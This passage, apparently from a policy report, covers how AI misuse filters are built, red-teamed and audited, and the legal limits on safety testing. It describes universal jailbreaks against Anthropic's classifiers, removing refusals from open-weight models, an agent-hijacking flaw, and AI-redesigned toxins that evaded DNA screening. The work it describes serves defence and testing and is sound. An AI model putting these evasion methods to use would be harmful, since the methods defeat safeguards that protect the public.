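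The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Under the Code, companies may restrict access to text detectors because the results are unreliable, but they are expected to widen access as the technology improves. A more reliable detector would also be more useful to someone trying to remove or forge the watermark. Better detection would therefore weaken the Code's reason for restricting access but strengthen the security reason, unless the improvement came from a watermark that people could check without learning how to copy it.

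## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: training data from a model that does not refuse

A company that defends its model with misuse filters usually has the access it needs already, whereas anyone checking a text for a watermark depends on the company that holds the key. Anthropic trains its filters for weapons-related requests on examples from a helpful-only model, which the public cannot use. The filters have done well in Anthropic's tests, but outsiders would find it hard to copy the method or check the results.

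### Why a filter needs harmful examples

A misuse classifier learns to distinguish harmful text from acceptable text by training on examples of both. For example, a chatbot should explain school chemistry but not how to purify a restricted chemical. A classifier trained only on crude, obviously malicious requests may learn to block anything that mentions chemicals. If it also has to screen the chatbot's answers, it needs examples of harmful answers as well as harmful questions.

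An ordinary chatbot refuses to write them, and a refusal labelled "harmful" teaches the classifier the wrong thing.

A helpful-only model will write the training examples, but making one requires control over a model's training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related questions and refusals from the data used in the later stages of training, then rewarding the model for answering every query.

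### How the classifiers learn

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's method:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes buying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted side includes common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.
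2. A helpful-only model writes questions covering every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes refusals, because even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses.
4. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. They add ordinary harmless material, which they collect from contractors and not from customers' chats, and train two classifiers on the result.

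Adding examples from the permitted side of the list improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a very lenient threshold to stay within that limit, so it lets more attacks through.

One classifier reads the user's request, and a second reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. The timing matters because text that has reached the user can't be taken back. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts it stopped the answer only after some harmful detail had appeared.

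The classifiers themselves don't have to start from a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues tried starting from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: a base model trained only to predict text, a version trained to be helpful and harmless, and a helpful-only version. The base model produced the best classifiers, probably because the other two had learned their own standards for what counts as harmful in later training.

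This defence needs samples of the helpful-only model's output, but not its weights. With GPT-2, publishing samples was an easy and fairly safe way to help outsiders build defences. Here the samples themselves are dangerous, because they include the detailed answers about making weapons that the filter is supposed to block.

### Attempts to break the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with an uncertainty range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's average answer. None of the participants' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

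The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks this much ought to be hard to get past, so this result is weak evidence about any filter a company could use.

A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. With the classifiers, Claude blocked over 95% of a set of computer-generated attacks, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

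Those averages understate the false positive rate on specialist questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry.

Anthropic's blog post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a week-long public test of a guarded model. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was in some ways harder on the classifiers than normal use, because participants could see from a grader whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers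 during the week, though it could in normal use.

### Filters that read the model's activations

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the two-classifier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, which took an average of 27 hours' work. They replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This cut the rate of serious weaknesses by more than half but cost 50% more to run.

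To save money, Anthropic puts a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheaper classifier reads all the traffic and passes on about 10% of it. Since it only escalates requests and never refuses them, its false alarms don't bother users.

The biggest saving came from using Claude's own activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to each token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

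p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the totals over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not set off the filter.

The probe takes almost no extra compute because Claude has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on all its layers would take about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

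In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The probe and the classifier make less similar errors than a pair of ordinary classifiers, so each catches some of what the other misses. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Running cost (two-classifier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
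|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

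The gain in accuracy is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% measured in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the two-classifier system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The numbers of serious weaknesses found are also small. If the final system were as weak as the one before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement. Even at the two-classifier system's rate, they would find one or none about one time in nine. Better evidence comes from a comparison on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, where a probe combined with a small classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone.

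Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the previous system, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe like this. Claude's customers receive text, while the activations stay on Anthropic's computers. Giving customers the probe wouldn't help, because its weights fit one model's activations and would be useless on another model.

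A company running an open-weight model can read the model's activations and train its own probe on them. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on only about a quarter of their training examples, and adding more did not help. The company would still need harmful examples to train on.

### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic's control over its training data also lets it correct a filter quickly. It launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that send some requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says these classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. However, they caught almost every biology query.

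Anthropic deliberately started with a broad filter because it was quick to build, and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5. People asking about lab results or symptoms should notice the difference most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less.

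The 85% figure doesn't show that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, because a more lenient threshold would also reduce the number of diverted requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no figures.

### What outsiders can build

Companies that run open-weight models get no filter from Anthropic, and may not want to depend on any single provider for one. They can choose from several open filters. The first to be widely used was Llama Guard, whose weights Meta published in December 2023.

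Llama Guard is open, but Meta needed privileged access to make it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) took the questions from a dataset of chatbot attacks that Anthropic had shared. They discarded the original answers and had an internal version of Llama write new ones, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. An independent group could have used the same questions, but would have needed another source of answers and experts to label them.

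Llama Guard matched or beat the content moderation tools then available on two public tests, one of which OpenAI had created. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison between an open filter and developers' own services. The comparison covers general moderation, such as hate speech and sexual content, and Meta's researchers acknowledge that the tools used different definitions of harm. Only 166 of Llama Guard's example prompts concerned illegal weapons of any kind, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with a specialised weapons filter.

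A newer open filter copies Anthropic's method more closely. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a constitution with 2,940 subcategories and a training set of about 1.26 million mostly synthetic prompts. For each harmful subcategory, Astroware created harmless prompts on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary, so that the filter would have to learn to recognize intent instead of keywords.

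HaloGuard's larger version, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 92.0 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 90.9, higher than open filters with up to 27 billion. This suggests that good training examples can make up for a large difference in size.

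But HaloGuard reads only prompts, so its developers avoided the hardest part of the data problem, because dangerous questions are much easier and safer to write than dangerous answers. They plan to cover answers in later versions.

HaloGuard's makers also compared it only with other open filters. Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, so they couldn't run them on the same tests. The published figures don't show which system is better, because they measure different things. HaloGuard's larger version wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts in tests that include many borderline prompts, while Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of everyday traffic that its system refused.

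Someone without training data could ask a strong chatbot to act as the filter. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with instructions alone and with 32 examples from their training data. Their trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run, even though they used the smaller Haiku model. This comparison is fairer because all the filters faced the same attacks. It suggests that training examples help more than access to a strong model, though Anthropic designed both the tests and the trained classifiers.

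Outsiders can also get harmful answers from open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports weapons-risk tests on versions of the open-weight Apertus models with the refusals removed. The answers looked realistic but lacked the information needed to make a weapon. A filter might still learn a lot from them, since it has to recognise a dangerous topic but doesn't have to check the chemistry. It is unclear whether the filter would work as well on a stronger model's more detailed answers. There is some reason to worry, because OpenAI's detectors lost accuracy when they were trained on text from a smaller GPT-2.

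Mixing sources causes another problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that filter makers often take harmless answers from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't. The filters learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, instead of judging the content. Better data can reduce this. The makers of one open filter included many kinds of safe answer to harmful questions, such as offering help with something else.

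Open filters also generally lack a probe, which would add a second check for little compute. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests four filters, including a later version of Llama Guard, and all of them judge the text alone. This is partly a choice, because a filter that reads only text works with any chatbot.

### Checking the developer's claims

Outsiders who want to check Anthropic's results face the same shortage of harmful answers. The company published its constitution for chemical weapons, and anyone with an account can test whether Claude refuses a question. Judging a partly successful attack is much harder, because Anthropic scored each attack by comparing Claude's answer with one from a helpful-only model, and outsiders have no such answer.

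Anthropic itself ran into refusals when it used ordinary Claude to grade submissions in the public challenge. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for one question. The effect was small, since Anthropic found that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all results. But the company could find and correct the errors because it had a helpful-only model and could rerun the grader with it.

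Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the harmful answers or the classifier's weights. The answers would help people build weapons, and anyone who had the weights could practise evading the classifier in private, as with a published text detector. But the makers of HaloGuard or Llama Guard could still send their filters to Anthropic, which could run them on its own computers against its recorded attacks, with the same limit on false alarms, and publish the scores. That would give independent builders their first direct measure of how far behind they are, without giving anyone a harmful answer.

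## Outside safety testing, and Britain's law on testing for child abuse images

Anthropic could run other people's filters on its own computers, but an outsider testing Anthropic's filters has only the access the company grants. For most risks, a developer can widen that access whenever it likes. Child sexual abuse images are an exception, because in Britain and the United States a tester who gets an image model to produce one may be committing a crime, even with the developer's full cooperation.

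### How much a tester needs to see

With ordinary query access, a tester can prove that a safeguard fails by producing one failure. It is much harder to show that a safeguard works. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users send, and the system blocks them all. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

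So the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. If the service receives 100,000 such requests a day, that still allows up to 100 failures a day. Attackers also keep and share whatever works, rather than choosing requests at random.

Casper and colleagues consider queries insufficient for a rigorous audit and describe what deeper access would add. A tester who can compute with the weights can work out which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of trying variations one at a time. Briefly retraining the model on a few examples can show whether a dangerous skill is missing or only suppressed, because a suppressed skill tends to return quickly.

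They also want testers to be able to examine a system's parts separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. If only the filter is blocking harmful requests, anyone who finds a way around it can get harmful answers from the model. Testers also have a much better idea of where to look if they have documents showing what the model was trained on and what the developer's own tests found.

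*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. The weights alone don't fully show how the system behaves in practice, since they don't include the filters that surround a model on a company's website.

The two positions are compatible. Queries are often enough to show that a model has a serious problem, but a developer that wants an outsider to conclude that it probably doesn't have one should expect to provide more access.

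Developers have reasonable objections to deeper access. A copy of the weights could leak, a tester could carry trade secrets to a competitor, and supporting the work takes engineers and computing time. Casper and colleagues would handle the risk of a leak by letting testers use the weights without copying them, for example in secure rooms on the developer's premises. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, can protect trade secrets. But a developer that watches every experiment learns exactly what the test covers, which is a drawback for the tester. The expense is probably the hardest to avoid, which is a reason to reserve the deepest access for the most capable models.

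### What government institutes have received

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI described the unusually deep access it had given the British institute, which included helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections on request so that testers could study the others. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about safeguards against biological misuse.

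CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent's instructions could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic reported that month that both institutes had tested its misuse classifiers before release, on versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. The institutes could see the classifiers' scores during the tests, so they knew how close each attack came to succeeding.

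These accounts come from the developers, who had an interest in making the partnerships look good. But they describe weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed, which is good evidence that the access was useful. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company could offer less access next time.

Less access can make a result hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It wrote that it had done the work in a relatively short time, with only simple software for turning the model into an agent, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores. The results were therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of what o3 could do, while readers of a safety test mainly want to know how dangerous the model could be.

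### Protection for uninvited testers

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and test models through ordinary accounts, which can break the rules they accepted. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies' policies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. A researcher who does so could lose the account or face legal action.

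*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks developers to make two voluntary commitments to people who test their models in good faith and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. The legal safe harbour is a commitment not to sue these testers, and the technical safe harbour is a commitment not to close their accounts for this work.

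The proposal's most important condition is that companies shouldn't be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time. Otherwise a company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues suggest a university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts were closed. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour.

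A safe harbour would not give anyone deeper access to a model. A company can also only promise not to use its own powers, so other legal risks remain. US copyright law, for example, bans breaking digital locks, and that rule might have covered jailbreaks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office has clarified that techniques for testing AI trustworthiness do not violate the rule. Criminal law on abuse images is a much bigger obstacle because no company can waive it.

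### Why Britain changed its law

British law already banned making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Lord Hanson was the Home Office minister taking the Crime and Policing Bill through the House of Lords. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), he explained that the law either prevented companies from testing whether their models could produce such material or made testing a significant legal risk, so they could not tell when a safeguard failed or whether a fix had worked.

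On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers do this work. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) supported it with figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Its headline said that reports had more than doubled, but the notes at the bottom of the announcement are more mixed:

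| AI-generated abuse material found by the IWF | January–October 2024 | January–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports (web pages with at least one illegal image or video) | 199 | 426 |
| Individual images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Images and videos in the most severe category | 2,621 | 3,086 |
| Images of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |

The IWF found material on more pages, and a larger share of it was extreme, but the total number of images and videos fell by 14%. Later figures show a clearer increase. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). The factsheet's percentage increase implies that the IWF identified only 13 in 2024. IWF (2026) reports that it found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

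These counts cover what one organisation found, so they also depend on where and how hard it looked. They are good evidence of a serious and growing problem, but they don't show which models produced the images. That matters because testing a company's model before release helps only if offenders would otherwise use that model. The government's factsheet describes offenders who take off-the-shelf models and train them further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. The IWF found one web page with links to such models for 128 named victims.

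### How the testing defence works

The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State create a defence for people authorised to test technology. The defence covers investigating whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, as a charity might do with a model seized from an offender. It also covers testing whether a tool could be used to create such material, as a company might do with its new image generator.

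The defence could protect testers who make or possess indecent images of children, or who show them to someone else, which they might need to do to confirm a result. It can also apply to other offences, including those involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. Hanson wrote that the government had widened an earlier version of the clause to cover text, such as advice on how to groom a child.

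The Act doesn't name any testers. The government's announcement gave AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples, and a government memorandum published by UK Parliament says that ministers could also authorise someone inside the Home Office. University researchers could presumably apply, but the Act doesn't guarantee that they would be accepted.

Most of the conditions have also not been set yet. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and can charge fees to recover their costs. The government promised an expert group to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the regulations need Parliament's approval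 and must include safeguards.

Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence through regulations. They don't seem to have made any by early December 2026, so testers are probably in much the same legal position as before the announcement.

Even once it exists, the defence won't give anyone a right to test a particular model. An authorised charity could download an open-weight model or use a public website, but it couldn't make a company hand over an unreleased model or stop the company from closing the charity's account. For that, it would still need something like the access agreements or safe harbours described above.

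If a tester in London sends a request to a model on a computer in California, the resulting image may be created in California, where a British authorisation offers no protection. American developers might therefore have to put a copy of the model on British computers before an authorised tester could use it without that legal risk. Query access is normally the cheapest and least risky kind to grant, but here the law could make it inadequate even if it were enough for the test itself.

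### The position in the United States

US federal law covers computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child being abused, and altered pictures of identifiable children. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without any real child because it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. Such images remain illegal if they are obscene. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that US and British law differ enough that an American ruling on AI abuse images would not hold in Britain.

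Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has written about how these rules apply to AI. The distinctions don't help a tester much, because a tester can't know beforehand whether an image will resemble a real child or what a court would consider obscene. Federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys or reports them. A serious test could easily produce three or more, and the defence covers only possession, while a tester is trying to find out whether the model will produce the images.

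Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a legal safe harbour. *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Stanford research recommended letting companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. She focuses on models that tens of millions of people use daily, where a failure could affect many people and the developer can still fix it.

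Riana Pfefferkorn renewed the call in January 2026, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws "don't adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution" and that this frightens companies away from testing. She asked Congress to hold hearings immediately, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

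Her precedent is the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith cybersecurity researchers, which came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, according to a summary by Newser. It is encouraging, but it was a policy about whom federal prosecutors would charge. A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer a statute, because a later administration can reverse such a policy, and the policy doesn't bind the states, which have their own abuse-image laws.

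Any exemption must also deal with offenders who claim they were only testing. Britain decides who qualifies before the work begins, so a person without an authorisation can't claim the defence. This is clearer than having a court judge motives afterwards, but every tester must wait for a minister's approval. An American law could instead protect anyone who met published conditions, such as registering the test and using a secure computer. That would be quicker for developers but probably harder to police.

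### Tests that avoid producing the images

In the meantime, testers have to rely on indirect evidence. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, says tests should reflect how offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". For image models those aims conflict, because offenders keep going until they get an image and testers have to stop before that point.

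*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out 15 unsolved problems in this area, several of which concern substitutes for direct testing. The paper is a collaboration between the child-protection charity Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University.

One option is to search the training data for known abuse images and remove them. This is worth doing regardless of what it proves about the model, but detection tools miss some images, and nobody knows how many can remain before a model learns from them. Even perfectly cleaned data would not rule out a model producing abuse images, because models can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen ordinary pictures of children and legal pornography might be able to merge the two.

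Testers can also check those two abilities separately, by asking for harmless pictures of children in one test and adult sexual content in another. The results are most useful when the model lacks one of the abilities. A model that really can't depict nudity is unlikely to produce abuse images without further training. But many general-purpose models can do both, and in those cases testers learn little about whether the safeguards would stop someone from combining them.

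A developer could learn more by disconnecting the image generator and sending requests to the filter alone, which would return a verdict without creating a picture. This is a practical use for the access to separate components that Casper and colleagues recommend. But it shows only whether the filter recognises the request, so it would miss a harmless-looking prompt that leads to an illegal picture. Kale and colleagues also warn that testers' prompts may not resemble those of real offenders, and there is no public benchmark for comparing filters.

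Kale and colleagues propose research on "image-free auditing", which would assess a model without generating images. A tester might examine the model's internal numbers for signs that it can combine the two concepts. If this worked, access to the weights could partly replace legal permission to create the images. But they describe this approach as unexplored, so regulators can't rely on it yet. Methods that recover a model's training images are more developed, but they work by prompting the model for abuse images, which is illegal in the United States.

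None of these checks covers what happens after a model's weights are released publicly. Offenders use simple software to fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers, which can give a model that seemed safe the ability to produce abuse images. Ideally, a researcher would study how well a model resists such training by training it on the forbidden images, but the same laws prevent this. Kale and colleagues suggest using harmless stand-ins, such as teaching a model two innocuous concepts and trying to stop it from combining them. That would be a useful start, but it is uncertain how well a method that works on harmless concepts would work against a determined offender.

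Direct testing gives better evidence than any of these substitutes, but looking at abuse images can cause lasting psychological harm, as earlier work on content moderators and police has shown. Software can blur or classify images before a person sees them, and a sensible testing scheme would generate such images only for questions that indirect methods can't answer.

### Whether testing should be a duty

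The British defence would allow developers to test their models but would not require them to. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, welcomed the plan and said it could be "a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted more. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quoted one response calling for a "mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision".

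The case for mandatory testing is fairly strong for large companies. Voluntary testing mostly reaches developers that care about the problem, and Kale and colleagues point out that companies may have little incentive to give outside auditors the access they need. A company that finds a weakness through testing also has to spend time and money fixing it, so a competitor that doesn't test can release its model sooner.

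But the government can't reasonably require a test that remains a crime, so the defence has to come before any duty to test. A duty would also need a standard for an adequate test, and Kale and colleagues find that no accepted one exists. They add that fixed tests quickly go out of date as offenders change their methods. A badly written duty could leave companies repeating an easy test every year and exposing more staff to the images for little benefit.

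Ministers can also put pressure on developers through Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets them extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services, including duties to assess and reduce risks. A company under such a duty would have to explain how it knew its safeguards worked, which would be difficult without testing, but it could choose the method. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

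This power covers internet services that can generate content, so it probably wouldn't apply to someone running a downloaded model at home. A separate offence in the Act covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying models for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was still not in force in the version of the Act published in August 2026.

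## DNA order screening tested with protein design models

In 2023, a team at Microsoft tested the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Using AI models that design proteins, it found that redesigned toxins could get past the checks. Anyone could download these models, and the team did not have to break the law to run its test, as people who test image models for child abuse material may have to. Screening companies had a fix long before the problem became public. The team then spent far longer deciding who should see the data.

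### How companies check an order

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. A synthesis company makes the DNA and ships it within days, but first runs two kinds of check, which *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The company also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated purpose is plausible.

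Screening software usually finds the most similar entry to an order in a comprehensive database and flags the order if that entry is a "sequence of concern", such as a gene from a controlled pathogen, as Abel, Alexanian and colleagues explain in *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026). Government lists aren't organised by sequence, so an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, compiles a shared database, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

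A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A typical chain has about 300 of them, so there are 20³⁰⁰ possible chains of that length. The sequence determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. But different sequences can fold into nearly the same shape, so a protein can keep its function while its sequence changes.

DNA synthesis companies had already dealt with an easier version of this problem. Biologists often rewrite a gene so that a particular host cell reads it more efficiently, which changes the DNA but not the protein. The companies began translating each order into its protein and comparing that too. Design models change the protein itself, so translating the DNA is no longer enough.

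### The test and the fix

While preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether open protein design models could disguise a toxin. They generated thousands of versions of ricin on a computer. The researchers recall in a Microsoft podcast that two large synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), ran these through their screening software, which missed them. The Tech (2025) reported that Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions of a toxin and caught almost none.

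A fix for ricin might have enabled the software to recognise only ricin, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. It generated more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four screening tools. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025) reports the results.

The team used software to predict each variant's shape rather than making the proteins, then scored how confident the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work. Before the fix, the screening tools differed greatly in how many of these variants they caught, and in some cases they flagged hardly any. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the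 tools caught 97% of them on average after the fix.

eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives a much lower average for the upgraded tools, 72%. The lower figure seems to cover all the variants, including those that the computer judged unlikely to work. The 97% is the more useful number for security, because a protein that does nothing is no threat. But it is only as good as the computer's scores. If some of the supposed duds would in fact be toxic, the true miss rate for dangerous variants could be higher than 3%.

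### Would the redesigned proteins work?

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the study. He told NPR that laboratory work would be an important check on its results but hard to do, because treaties against biological weapons might forbid it (Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025)). Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs may be impractical to make.

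Researchers partly avoided the legal problem by redesigning and making harmless proteins instead of toxins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the design models they tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps its function and looks different enough to evade the patched software. This is the best evidence so far that the patch works in practice, but it is indirect, because toxins may tolerate changes differently from the harmless proteins.

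The same 2026 paper reports a harder test, in which the four patched tools had to recognise redesigned sequences that the researchers had broken into pieces. Two tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though upgraded versions of both improved. The test used only variants that at least three of the four tools had caught when whole in the original study. This favoured the tools, so the results provide little evidence about the variants that were hardest to catch.

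Wittmann and his co-authors do not expect the fix to last. All four tools caught less as the pieces became less similar to the original protein. They conclude that existing software will become ineffective if design models learn to produce working proteins that bear very little resemblance to natural ones.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks relying on DNA orders as a choke point is already a mistake. He called the test weak and said the patched tools "fail a lot", Fudzilla reported. Adam Clore of IDT, a co-author of the study, agrees that the defenders are in "something of an arms race", according to HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*. But he regards synthesis as the most practical bottleneck available.

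Some of this disagreement is about how many attackers there are. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist, told NPR that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. An imperfect check may be enough when serious attempts are that rare, although Twist could refer only the orders it noticed.

### Repair before publication

The team borrowed its procedure from computer security, where researchers who find an unknown flaw (a "zero-day") keep it secret until a patch is ready. A White House biosecurity official called the ricin result the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

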